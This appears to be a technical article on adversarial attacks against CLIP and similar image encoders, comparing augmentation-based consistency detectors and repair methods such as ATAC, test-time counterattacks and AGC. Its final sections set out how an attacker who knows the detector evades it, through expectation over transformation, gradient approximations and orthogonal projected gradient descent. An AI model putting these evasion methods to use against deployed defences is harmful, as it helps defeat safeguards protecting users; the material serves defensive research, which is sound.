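On 13 datasets, PGD reduced CLIP's average accuracy from 62.57% on clean images to 0.11%. ATAC raised accuracy on the adversarial images to 80.94%, which is higher than CLIP alone achieved on clean images. On clean images, ATAC lowered accuracy to 60.20%.

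The oddest case is Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. CLIP gets 15% of the clean photographs right, but 66% after an attack followed by ATAC's correction. The photographs can't have become more informative about their location, so the extra information must come from the attacker.

An untargeted attack usually starts from the correct label and pushes the embedding away from it, so the direction of the push reveals that label. ATAC moves the embedding back along that direction and well past its starting point, where it can match the correct label better than the clean photograph did. Liu and colleagues also report higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones and give the same explanation.

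Su and Balogh tested it on six datasets by changing how much the attacker used the correct label:

| Attack | CLIP alone | CLIP with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD, 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD with a huge budget, 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong answer | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| PGD without labels, which only moves the embedding away from its original position | 10.04% | 37.51% |
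| Targeted PGD, which aims for a chosen wrong label | 0.21% | 35.44% |

CLIP's average accuracy on clean images from these datasets is about 61%. ATAC's average exceeds that only under the attacks that push hardest away from the correct label. The label-free attack is also less effective than the others, so the 37.51% includes some images that CLIP would have got right anyway.

These accuracies after correction don't directly measure detection. Su and Balogh expected early stopping to scatter the drifts more, which would also weaken detection. They expected the label-free attack to produce drifts that still agree with each other but don't point back to the right answer. In that case, a detector could work even though the correction fails.

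An AUC near 1 on untargeted PGD is weak evidence of how well a detector handles attacks with other objectives. This matters for shared encoders, where an attacker may never use the correct label. Zhang and colleagues' targeted attacks didn't use it and still left a wide gap in consistency scores, so the distance signal evidently doesn't depend on the attacker using the label. ATAC's correction does benefit when the attacker uses it, and attackers who know about the method can remove most of ATAC's advantage.

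### Adversarial images that barely move

One result seems to contradict all of this. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), adversarial images are more stable than clean ones when the change is very small. Xing and colleagues added random noise n to each image and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Xing and colleagues measured how far image embeddings moved when noise was added, averaging over 100 images from each of 16 datasets. With weak noise, the embeddings of adversarial images moved unusually little, an effect they call "false stability". With stronger noise, the movement grew disproportionately for adversarial images and more steadily for clean ones. An earlier study by Wu and colleagues had found adversarial images more sensitive to small noise, but its defence used models trained to resist attacks.

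Because of false stability, a defender whose only augmentation is very weak noise should reverse the consistency check and suspect images whose embeddings hardly move.

Xing and colleagues explain the effect with a first-order approximation, f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + J·n, where the matrix J gives how much each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. They argue that an attack follows the direction the encoder responds to most, and that random noise has only a tiny component in that direction.

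The argument seems incomplete, because random noise has an equally tiny component in any given direction at a clean image. If the noise in each pixel value is independent with variance σ², the average squared movement is σ² times the sum of the squares of all the entries in J. For an adversarial image to be more stable, the encoder has to be less sensitive overall at that image, and the derivation doesn't show why this would be so. It may be because PGD keeps increasing its objective until further steps gain little, so it tends to stop in flat regions.

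Xing and colleagues turned the observation into a defence called test-time counterattacks:

1. Add random noise to the image and measure the relative movement of its embedding.
2. If the movement is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and stop.
3. Otherwise, run a few steps of PGD that push the embedding as far as possible from its current position.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the image with that average added.

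The defender doesn't know the right answer, so the counterattack only moves the embedding away from a position that is probably wrong. On 16 datasets, it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17% under a 1/255 attack, and from 0.09% to 20.63% under a 4/255 attack. With random noise of up to 4/255 instead of a counterattack, accuracy was 3.86% under the weaker attack and 0.06% under the stronger one.

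### The size of the change

The two findings are compatible because they involve changes of different sizes. When Malik and colleagues increased the noise, adversarial embeddings at first moved slightly less than clean ones, but under strong noise they moved much more. The same happened with attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and with an attack that used only the image encoder. It also happened with Gaussian noise, colour changes and geometric changes.

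One explanation is that an attack puts an image's embedding in a small, isolated region. Weak noise doesn't move the embedding out of that region, but stronger noise does, and the embedding then moves a long way. The embeddings of clean images lie in a broad region where neighbouring points have similar meanings, so they move more gradually as the noise gets stronger.

If this explanation is right, the difference should vanish in models that handle adversarial images properly. Malik and colleagues tested FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, two versions of CLIP trained on adversarial images. In both, the curves for clean and adversarial images nearly coincided. This supports the explanation, and also means a defender can't expect a drift-based detector to work on such a model.

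The size of the noise also explains conflicting reports about noise as a defence. Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* that simply adding Gaussian noise greatly improves CLIP's performance, while Xing and colleagues found almost no benefit from random noise. When Malik and colleagues ran Tong and colleagues' method, noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, or about 31/255, worked best. Xing and colleagues had only tested noise up to 4/255.

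Strong noise is also the better alarm. Malik and colleagues used noise of up to 24/255 and flagged images whose embeddings moved by more than 0.85. If the embeddings have length 1, that corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.85²/2, or about 0.64. They then used this alarm to trigger the counterattack in place of the original one:

| Alarm | Clean images flagged | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, adversarial |
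|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise, little movement | more than 25% | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Strong noise, much movement | less than 10% | 73.2% | 69.6% |

Even the better alarm flags far more than the 5% of clean images that Kadvil and colleagues allow. Malik and colleagues chose its settings to maximize the average of clean and adversarial accuracy and did not target a particular false-alarm rate.

Near the point where the curves cross, a single measurement can't separate the two kinds of image. Brahma and Biswas therefore measure the movement at two noise levels and use the relative change between them (*Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*). Suppose a clean embedding moves by 0.20 at the lower level and 0.22 at the higher one, while an adversarial embedding moves by 0.15 and then 0.21. The second measurements are almost the same,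 but the increase is 10% for the clean image and 40% for the adversarial one.

In tests on 15 datasets with PGD at 4/255, a defence using this signal reached an average accuracy of 48.73%, compared with 21.45% for test-time counterattacks. Accuracy on clean images was 60.92%, down from 64.42% for CLIP alone. Clean and adversarial images still overlap on this signal, so a lower threshold catches more adversarial images but also flags more clean ones. The drop in clean accuracy varies by dataset and was 11 percentage points on photographs of food.

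Ordinary augmentations seem to be large changes even when they look mild to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change the pixel values near every sharp edge by far more than 4/255. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* compares movement under augmentations with movement under weak noise on 20 datasets. Its augmentations are rotations of up to 5 degrees together with slight shifts, blur, noise and changes of colour. Movement under these augmentations grew steadily with the attacker's budget on every dataset. Movement under weak noise rose, fell or levelled off, depending on the dataset. For sketches of ImageNet objects, it rose as the budget increased from 1/255 to 4/255, then fell at 8/255.

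A defence that relies on weak noise can therefore be very sensitive to its settings. Malik and colleagues measured 69.7% accuracy on adversarial images with test-time counterattacks. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* reports 4.3% on the same eight datasets, also with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 and a CLIP model of the same size. The models had different training data, which may explain some of the difference, but the noise level may explain more. Malik and colleagues tried several combinations of noise and threshold, with noise of up to 2/255, and kept the best. The original method uses noise as large as the counterattack's budget, normally 4/255, and a fixed threshold of 0.2. If that noise moves an adversarial embedding by more than 0.2, the defence treats the image as clean and does not start the counterattack.

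## Which augmentations separate best

A good augmentation moves the embedding of a clean image very little and the embedding of an adversarial image a lot, and the size of each shift varies little from image to image. An unaltered copy would give every input a score of 1, and a blacked-out copy would give nearly every input a low score, so neither would separate clean images from adversarial ones.

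We can put the three requirements into one number by dividing the gap by the typical spread of the scores:

d = (clean average − adversarial average) / √[ (σ_clean² + σ_adv²) / 2 ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of each group. If the scores follow a normal distribution, d = 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, d = 3 to 0.98 and d = 5 to 0.9998. Above about 5, further increases in d make little practical difference.

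### Six augmentations on two encoders

The average gap of 0.51 that Zhang and colleagues found on ImageBind combines six augmentations that differ a great deal. The last two columns give d for ImageBind and AudioCLIP, worked out from their averages and deviations:

| Augmentation | Clean, ImageBind | Adversarial, ImageBind | Gap | d, ImageBind | d, AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.07 | 0.65 | 11 | 9.0 |
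| Mirror image | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.09 | 0.57 | 7.8 | 13 |
| Small rotation or shift | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.26 ± 0.10 | 0.61 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Blur | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.54 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Colour jitter | 0.89 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.19 | 0.39 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Change of perspective | 0.94 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The top four augmentations all separate this attack almost perfectly, and their order means little. JPEG compression ranks first on ImageBind, but the mirror image ranks first on AudioCLIP. The deviations come from 100 photographs and have only two decimals, so a d of 11 could easily be 10 or 12.

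Colour jitter is clearly worse. Clean images score 0.89, about the same as with JPEG compression, but adversarial images keep half of their similarity. In the earlier example of alternating changes of +4 and −4, reducing the brightness to 80% gives +3.2 and −3.2, so every change still pushes in the direction the attacker chose. Colour jitter also varies in strength from one draw to the next, which may explain why its adversarial scores are so spread out.

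### A warp that may have run only half the time

The perspective change ranks last mainly because its adversarial scores have a deviation of 0.38, which is very large for scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1. The most likely explanation is that the program left about half of the images unwarped. Random augmentations, including the standard random flip, often leave some images unchanged. When the program skips the warp, the copy is identical to the original and the score is exactly 1.

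The numbers fit this explanation well. If half of the adversarial scores are 1 and the rest average m, then

(1 + m)/2 = 0.64, so m ≈ 0.29

Two equal groups of scores at 1 and 0.29 have a standard deviation of (1 − 0.29)/2, or about 0.36, even if the scores within each group are identical. The reported figure is 0.38. For clean images, the same calculation gives an average of 0.88 for the warped half and a standard deviation of at least 0.06, compared with a reported 0.07. AudioCLIP's scores follow the same pattern.

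The mirror-image augmentation must have been applied every time, because its adversarial scores could hardly have averaged as low as 0.40 if half of them had been 1.

The paper doesn't give the settings of the perspective change, so this explanation is an inference. Zhang and colleagues published the script that produced the scores, so anyone could test the explanation by forcing the perspective change to run on every image.

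If this explanation is right, the perspective change is a good augmentation with a bad setting. On the images it altered, the gap was about 0.59, close to that of the small rotation. Applying it to every image would have raised the average gap over all six augmentations from 0.51 to about 0.56. With the same setting, a detector that relied on this augmentation alone would perform poorly, with an AUC of only about 0.63, because about half of the adversarial images would be unaltered, get a perfect score and pass at any threshold.

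### JPEG falls from first to last

A second set of measurements on ImageBind gives a different order. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) applied the same six kinds of augmentation, with fixed settings, to 100 photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection in the style of ImageNet. The paper is mainly about a new attack, but they also ran a standard one, with a budget of 32/255, that only moves the embedding towards a target text. They scored each image as soon as its target alignment (the cosine similarity between its embedding and the target's) reached 0.7.

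| Augmentation and setting | Clean | Adversarial | Gap | Gap in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 5 by 5 pixels | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rotation by 10°, with a slight shift, shrink and shear | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Change of perspective, distortion 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Mirror image | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Colour jitter | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
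| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The perspective change has a gap of 0.63 with a warp that presumably ran every time. This is close to the 0.59 inferred for the images that Zhang and colleagues' program did warp, and the match is the best independent support for the explanation above.

JPEG compression drops from first place to last, probably in part because of the larger budget. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer patterns. Suppose the step for one fine pattern is 20 and the photograph contains none of that pattern. If the attacker adds it with a strength of 8, the compression rounds this to 0. With twice the budget, the attacker can add 16, which rounds to 20 and survives.

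The strength of the compression matters too. Harder compression uses larger rounding steps and removes more of an attack. Clean images had a similarity of 0.88 with their compressed copies in the earlier experiment and 0.93 in this one, so Zhang and colleagues may have compressed their images harder.

The two experiments agree only on mirroring, which has no strength setting. To two decimals, both give 0.97 for clean images and 0.40 for adversarial ones, even though one attack had twice the budget of the other. This suggests that strength settings explain more of the disagreement on other augmentations than the attacks do. It isn't conclusive, because Sawai and Zhou also scored their images at a lower target alignment than Zhang and colleagues' attack reached, and the differences in budget and alignment could have cancelled out.

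The results for blur show how much an augmentation's settings can matter. The adversarial scores are almost the same in the two experiments, at 0.21 and 0.19. But the clean score is 0.75 in the first and 0.91 in Sawai and Zhou's, presumably because they blurred more gently. Their blur was enough to break the attack, so a stronger one would only have disturbed the clean images more.

Sawai and Zhou don't report the spread of scores for each augmentation, so we can't calculate d. A gap of 0.44 may still separate the two groups very well if the scores vary little.

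### Rotations, colours and extra copies

Su and Balogh compared sets of augmentations in ATAC, which corrects an image's embedding when the embeddings of its augmented copies drift in similar directions. They attacked CLIP with ten steps of PGD at 4/255 on five image datasets and measured its accuracy after the correction. Without a defence, CLIP classified 65.4% of clean images correctly and none of the adversarial ones.

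| Altered copies | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image; rotations of ±15° and ±30° | 76.6% | 64.9% |
| Mirror image; rotations of +15°, −20°, −25° and +30° | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Two flips and eight rotations | 66.4% | 65.3% |
| Random flips and rotations, each with a 50% chance | 33.1% | 65.2% |
| Five random colour jitters | 2.7% | 65.0% |

Symmetrical rotations made no difference, though Su and Balogh had expected them to help because the side effects of turning an image left and right might cancel out.

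Colour jitter alone was almost useless. Su and Balogh attribute this to CLIP's sensitivity to colour changes, which move the embedding of any image. The scores from ImageBind and AudioCLIP suggest a different cause, because colour jitter moved clean embeddings no more than most other augmentations did but left more of the attack intact. In either case, the adversarial copies don't drift in consistent enough directions to trigger ATAC's correction. Clean accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the correction was rarely applied.

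Like a perspective change that runs half the time, the random set leaves some copies unaltered. An unaltered copy has zero drift and therefore no direction, so it can't raise the agreement score.

Ten copies did worse than five, and Su and Balogh conclude that adding augmentations doesn't reliably help. The fixed threshold may be part of the reason. They kept it at 0.85, but the agreement score tends to fall as the number of copies rises. In the rough model used earlier for that score, a threshold of 0.85 flags originals that are more than 1.4 times as far from the centre as their copies if there are five copies, and more than 1.5 times as far if there are ten. Flagging fewer inputs would also explain why clean accuracy rose to within 0.1 points of CLIP's accuracy without a defence. The larger set also included an upside-down copy, which probably scattered the drifts further. A defender who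 changes the number of copies should retune the threshold before deciding that the extra ones are harmful.

These figures measure how well ATAC repairs an embedding, so they are only indirect evidence about detection. A set of augmentations could separate clean and adversarial images well and still score poorly here if 0.85 is the wrong threshold for it.

### Which way the embedding moves

Another way to rank augmentations is to ask whether they move an adversarial embedding back towards the right answer. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, did this for CLIP. They start from the classification margin, which is the embedding's similarity to the correct label minus its similarity to the closest wrong one:

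m(z) = z · t_correct − z · t_wrong

A positive margin means that CLIP gets the image right. All the embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. If z is the adversarial embedding and a is the embedding of an altered copy, the direction from z towards a along the surface is

u = (a − (a · z) z) / ‖a − (a · z) z‖

and the margin initially changes at the rate

u · t_correct − u · t_wrong

Suppose z = (1, 0), the correct label is at (0.28, 0.96) and the wrong one is at (0.96, 0.28). The margin is 0.28 − 0.96 = −0.68, so CLIP gets the image wrong. An altered copy at (0.6, 0.8) gives u = (0, 1) and a rate of 0.96 − 0.28 = +0.68, so moving towards this copy raises the margin. A copy at (0.6, −0.8) gives u = (0, −1) and a rate of −0.68, so moving towards it lowers the margin. Both copies have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original, so a consistency score would be the same for both.

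Li and colleagues calculated this rate for many kinds of augmentation, averaging the results for weak, medium and strong versions where the strength was adjustable. On all three versions of CLIP they tested, an augmentation's rate correlated strongly with CLIP's accuracy on adversarial images when it used that augmentation as a defence. Calculating the rate requires the correct label, so a defender can use it to choose an augmentation in advance but not to check an incoming image.

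The perspective change ranked first, and rotation, mirroring and three kinds of crop took the next five places. All six move pixels without changing colours. This agrees with ATAC's results and both sets of ImageBind scores, if we allow for the fact that the perspective change seems to have run only half the time.

Moderate warping worked best. As the warping got stronger, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy on adversarial images rose and then fell as the warping began to destroy the content. The number of augmented copies made little difference.

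Averaging CLIP's predictions over 32 perspective-transformed copies of each image gave 40.0% accuracy on adversarial images from eight collections. The attack was 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. CLIP alone got 0.0%, and TTP, a more elaborate padding method, got 39.7%. Averaging did slightly better than TTP on two of the three versions of CLIP and slightly worse on the third.

The full AGC method moves the embedding towards the copies and past them, and it decides how far to go with the help of

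dev = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − zᵢ · z)

This is 1 minus the consistency score. A detector compares the score with a threshold, while AGC applies a larger correction to less consistent images. AGC raised accuracy on adversarial images to 82.9%, well above CLIP's 57.4% on clean ones. As with ATAC, the attack probably leaks the correct label. The same leak may affect the ranking, because the ranking measures how well each augmentation reverses the attacker's push. An attack with a chosen target could produce a different order.

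Li and colleagues also found that mixing types of augmentation lowered accuracy on adversarial images. They kept the total at 64 copies, so the mixed sets had fewer copies of each type. Their explanation is that different augmentations move the embedding in different directions, which makes it harder to estimate where it should go. A consistency score doesn't have this problem because it uses only the distance to each copy. Their result is therefore a reason to use one type of augmentation for repairing embeddings, but not to avoid mixtures for detection.

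### Flips and slight zooms

Flips also work well for ordinary classifiers, which supports the idea that the effect doesn't depend on CLIP. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared a classifier's list of probabilities F(x) for an image with the list for an altered copy. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

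D = Σ_c F_c(x) · log [ F_c(x) / F_c(t(x)) ]

The sum runs over all classes c, and t is the alteration. A high value is suspicious. For an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that took no account of the detector, they report these AUCs:

| Alteration | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.966 |
| Enlarging by 5% | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.964 |
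| Changing the brightness curve | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.941 |

The brightness change separated adversarial inputs least well every time, though not by much. Averaging the results of several augmentations, or taking the most suspicious result, worked about as well as using a single augmentation.

Bahat and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without mirrored images and found no meaningful difference in how well a detector based on mirroring worked. They argue that training on mirrored images teaches a classifier to give both versions the correct label, but doesn't force it to treat any particular image and its mirror image alike.

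### The evidence on crops

Neither set of ImageBind scores includes crops, although they are among the most common augmentations. The results of Bahat and colleagues are some evidence that crops work, because enlarging an image by 5% and keeping the original frame is a mild crop that leaves about 91% of the picture. Li and colleagues' results are also evidence, since three of their top six augmentations are kinds of crop.

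Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) ran a more direct test on deepfake detectors in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*. They made 1,002 fake portraits for a competition and altered them by up to 2/255 so that twelve detectors would accept them as real. They then took three crops of each portrait: a central square with 56% of the area, a random square of the same size, and a crop around the face. For each crop, they measured the change in eight detectors' estimates of the probability that the image was fake.

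The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the choice of crop. The best single signals were the central crop with one detector and the face crop with another, each with an AUC of 0.761. A random crop reached 0.757. But the central crop had an AUC of only 0.557 with a different detector, and some combinations fell to 0.338, which means that clean images changed more than adversarial ones.

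Using all 24 signals together worked much better. A logistic regression trained on them had an AUC of 0.971, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 0.981. Evidently, patterns across several models can be used to detect attacks that can't be detected reliably with any single model.

However, the combined detector often mistook ordinary compressed images for attacked ones. Kim and colleagues re-saved real photographs as JPEGs and found that the 24 signals were then almost the same as those for attacked images. Among the competition's test images, the detector falsely flagged 87% of those with an estimated JPEG quality below 50, compared with 6.7% of those at 90 or above. This is a serious weakness because most photographs online are JPEGs, and many have been compressed several times.

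The comparison with encoder-based detectors is loose for two reasons. Kim and colleagues measured probabilities instead of embeddings, and a probability already near 0 or 1 can stay almost the same despite a large change inside the model. Their attack also wasn't fully standard, because it simulated JPEG compression at every step and often resized the image at random, which may have made the result less sensitive to crops. The AUC of 0.76 therefore probably understates how well crops would detect a simpler attack, although it is also the best of 24 results.

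They later replaced the crops with a 3-by-3-pixel median filter and measured the model's raw output before it was converted into a probability. On the competition portraits, the AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.98 across six detectors built on the same CLIP encoder. Their developers had adapted the encoder to deepfakes in different ways, so a ranking of augmentations may not hold even between two versions of one encoder. A linear classifier on top of unaltered CLIP reached 0.91.

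When Kim and colleagues compressed the images to JPEG quality 80 before the check, the best AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.79. On uncompressed images, a 3 by 3 median filter contributed most to a combination of four filters. After compression, it contributed almost nothing and a 5 by 5 filter contributed most, probably because JPEG had already removed the finest detail. At quality 70 or below, none of their filters gave a usable signal.

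### Choosing a set

For ordinary photographs, a mirror image, a small rotation and a gentle blur are a sensible starting set. Their average gap is 0.57 in Zhang and colleagues' ImageBind scores, compared with 0.51 for all six augmentations, and 0.66 in Sawai and Zhou's, compared with 0.59. They also need four passes through the encoder instead of seven. We picked these three after seeing the scores, so their advantage will probably be smaller on new images.

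If users upload a lot of text, a mild perspective change or crop is a reasonable substitute for the mirror image. JPEG compression can be excellent, but its result depends heavily on the quality setting and the attacker's budget. Colour jitter adds little. The program should apply every chosen augmentation every time, at a fixed strength. The clean images used to set the threshold should have the same kind of compression as the users' uploads.

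This ranking only holds for attackers who ignore the detector. Bahat and colleagues also ran a targeted attack that tried both to fool an ImageNet classifier and to keep the divergence below the detector's threshold, which allowed 1% false alarms. They tried the detector with the classifier's usual probabilities and with a "low-temperature" version, which exaggerates the differences between classes so that the comparison depends mostly on the few most likely ones.

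| Alteration | Attacks that got through, usual probabilities | Attacks that got through, low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 100% | 53% |
| Enlarging by 3% | 97% | 55% |
| Shifting by half a pixel | 93% | 84% |

Only 2% of attacks got past the mirror-image check when the attacker didn't know about it. With the usual probabilities, 100% got past when the attacker did know, using changes that were only slightly larger and still hard to see. The low temperature stopped nearly half of the attacks on the check and made the successful ones visible, with an average largest change of about 51/255. It may also have made the gradients less useful to the attacker. If so, a better attack could be more effective.

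Of the three augmentations, the half-pixel shift was the hardest to get past with the usual probabilities and the easiest at the low temperature. Mirroring worked best in Bahat and colleagues' tests against attackers unaware of the detector, but it was the only one that every attack got past once the attacker included it in the optimisation.

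## How an attacker optimises against the detector

An attacker who knows about the consistency check needs an altered image x′ that meets three conditions at once:

- cos( f(x′), t ) ≥ a, so that the encoder misreads the image
- s(x′) ≥ τ, so that the detector doesn't flag it
- |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j, so that the change stays within the budget

Here t is the embedding the attacker wants to imitate, and a is the target alignment the attack needs. PGD enforces the budget by clipping any colour value that has changed too much. The other two conditions depend on a neural network, and there is no simple way to find the nearest image with a high enough score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this makes detectors harder to attack than plain models. Without a detector,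 the attacker optimises for fooling the model and treats the budget as a limit. A detector adds a second difficult condition, which standard PGD is not designed to handle.

The attacker can calculate exact gradients through most of the augmentations, because flips, crops, blurs and small rotations all compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones. The main drawback is the extra computing time, because with six augmentations each step of the attack needs seven passes through the encoder instead of one.

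The attacker may not even have to optimise the consistency score directly. If two embeddings are each within an angle θ of the target, they are at most 2θ apart. So if the image and all its altered copies have a target alignment of at least a, the consistency score is at least

cos(2θ) = 2a² − 1

At the threshold of 0.768 estimated earlier for ImageBind, an alignment of about 0.94 with the target is always enough to pass the check. If the embeddings differ from the target in unrelated directions, the score is closer to a², where a is the alignment, and about 0.88 is enough. Zhang and colleagues' standard attack already reached an average alignment of 0.96 on the unaltered image at a budget of 16/255. An attacker who can get similar alignments on the altered copies passes the check automatically.

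### Averaging over augmentations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard way of making an attack survive augmentation, which they called expectation over transformation. At every step, the program draws several random augmentations, computes the attacker's loss on each altered copy and follows the gradient of the average. For an encoder, the quantity to minimise is

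L(x′) = −(1/m) Σᵢ cos( f(Tᵢ(x′)), t )

with m new augmentations T₁, …, Tₘ at each step.

Suppose one pattern of changes raises the target alignment by 0.6 on the original image but lowers it by 0.5 on the mirror image, while another raises it by 0.3 on both. A standard attack optimises only on the original image, so it picks the first pattern. An attack that averages over both images picks the second, because its average gain is 0.3, compared with 0.05 for the first.

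They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. The augmentations were random changes of size, angle, position and brightness, plus noise. Across 1,000 new random augmentations of each image, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct one 0.9%. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them.

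A perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of augmentations. The experiment penalised visible colour differences but set no maximum change per pixel, so we can't tell from the 96.4% what an attacker can do within a limit such as 8/255.

Later attacks did work within fixed budgets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. One defence resized each image randomly and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and had described an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over random draws reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of about 8/255, even when it had to work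 ten times out of ten to count as successful.

When a defence averages predictions over several augmented inputs, the attack has to include that averaging in its optimisation. *Mixup Inference*, a 2020 defence, blends each image with several others and averages the classifier's predictions. The original evaluation ran separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at roughly 57%, because averaging several failed attacks mostly produces another failed attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) instead computed the gradient through the whole blending procedure at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% the classifier had without the defence.

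### Steps without useful gradients

JPEG compression is harder to attack because it rounds. In the earlier example with a step size of 20, pattern strengths of 3, 5 and 8 all round to 0. A tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the compressed version, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the image.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get round this with what they call backward pass differentiable approximation. The program compresses the image as usual and runs the model on the result. When it works backwards to find the gradient, it pretends that the compression did nothing. If g is the compression, this means

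∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The approximation works because a compressed photograph looks much like the original. Raising a pattern's strength from 8 to 9 may not change its rounded value, but raising it to 28 changes that value from 0 to 20. The estimated gradient is therefore wrong for small changes but roughly right for larger ones, so the attack needs more steps. It also has to use the real compression in the forward calculation, because using the approximation in both directions works much less well or not at all.

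Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used these tools against five image transformations that another group had proposed as defences. They used averaging against random cropping, and the approximation against JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. They needed both for the remaining two, which rebuild parts of the image. The designers had reported accuracy of over 60% for their strongest versions. The attacks reduced it to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time, at the smallest budget the designers had considered. Zhang and colleagues also built images that fool ImageBind after JPEG compression.

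Treating the difficult step as if it did nothing is sometimes too crude, and the attacker needs a smooth approximation of it instead. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of on-off switches, so that a brighter pixel turns on more of them. Under the designers' attack, accuracy was 50% at a perturbation size of about 8/255. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each switch with a gradual ramp in the backward calculation, accuracy fell to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues warn, however, that this method only works on functions that are already almost smooth.

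### Two goals and one budget

The obvious way to fool a model and a detector together is to add their losses:

L = L_fool + λ · L_detect

The weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the attack fools the model but the detector flags the image. If it is too large, the image evades the detector but the model still classifies it correctly. A weight that works near the end of the attack may fail at the start, because gradient sizes change during the attack.

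In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attacks that didn't take them into account. One of the ten, which blurred every image with a 3 by 3 average, removed 80% of standard low-confidence attacks. But an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as another layer of the network. When Carlini and Wagner included it in the gradient calculation, the attack needed no larger a perturbation than before.

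The hardest of the ten detectors to beat was also a kind of consistency check. It ran each image through the network 30 times, switching off random internal units each time, and flagged images whose predictions varied. It caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when attackers ignored it.

The first attack on this detector combined the classifier's loss with the measure of variation, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The measure used probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no fixed weight could balance the two goals. The next attack dropped the measure and minimised the ordinary attack loss averaged over a chosen set of randomised versions of the network. If every version gives the attacker's label, the predictions hardly vary. This attack worked on 98% of images. The perturbations for CIFAR-10 had to be about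 five times as large as without the detector, but a person still couldn't see them.

Bryniarski and colleagues take a different approach to balancing the two conditions, fooling the model and passing the detector. They call the main problem "perturbation waste", which happens when an attack uses its perturbation budget to satisfy one condition by a wide margin while the other still fails. If the detector's threshold is 0.77, an image with a consistency score of 0.95 is no better for the attacker than one with 0.80, and the attack could have used the extra perturbation to fool the model.

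The first of two proposed remedies, selective gradient descent, drops λ and works on one goal at a time. Each step helps to fool the model if it doesn't yet give the attacker's answer, and otherwise helps to evade the detector. A step can undo the previous one, though, because the two goals often require nearly opposite changes to the input.

Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. Let a be the direction that best helps to fool the model and b the direction that best raises the consistency score. When working on the model, the program moves along

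u = a − [ (a · b) / (b · b) ] b

Suppose a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 0). Moving along a would lower the consistency score, because a · b = −2. The formula gives u = (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 0) = (0, 1). Moving along u still helps to fool the model, since u · a = 1, and leaves the consistency score unchanged to a first approximation, since u · b = 0. If a and b are exactly opposite, u is zero and the method gives no step. This is unlikely when an image has thousands of colour values.

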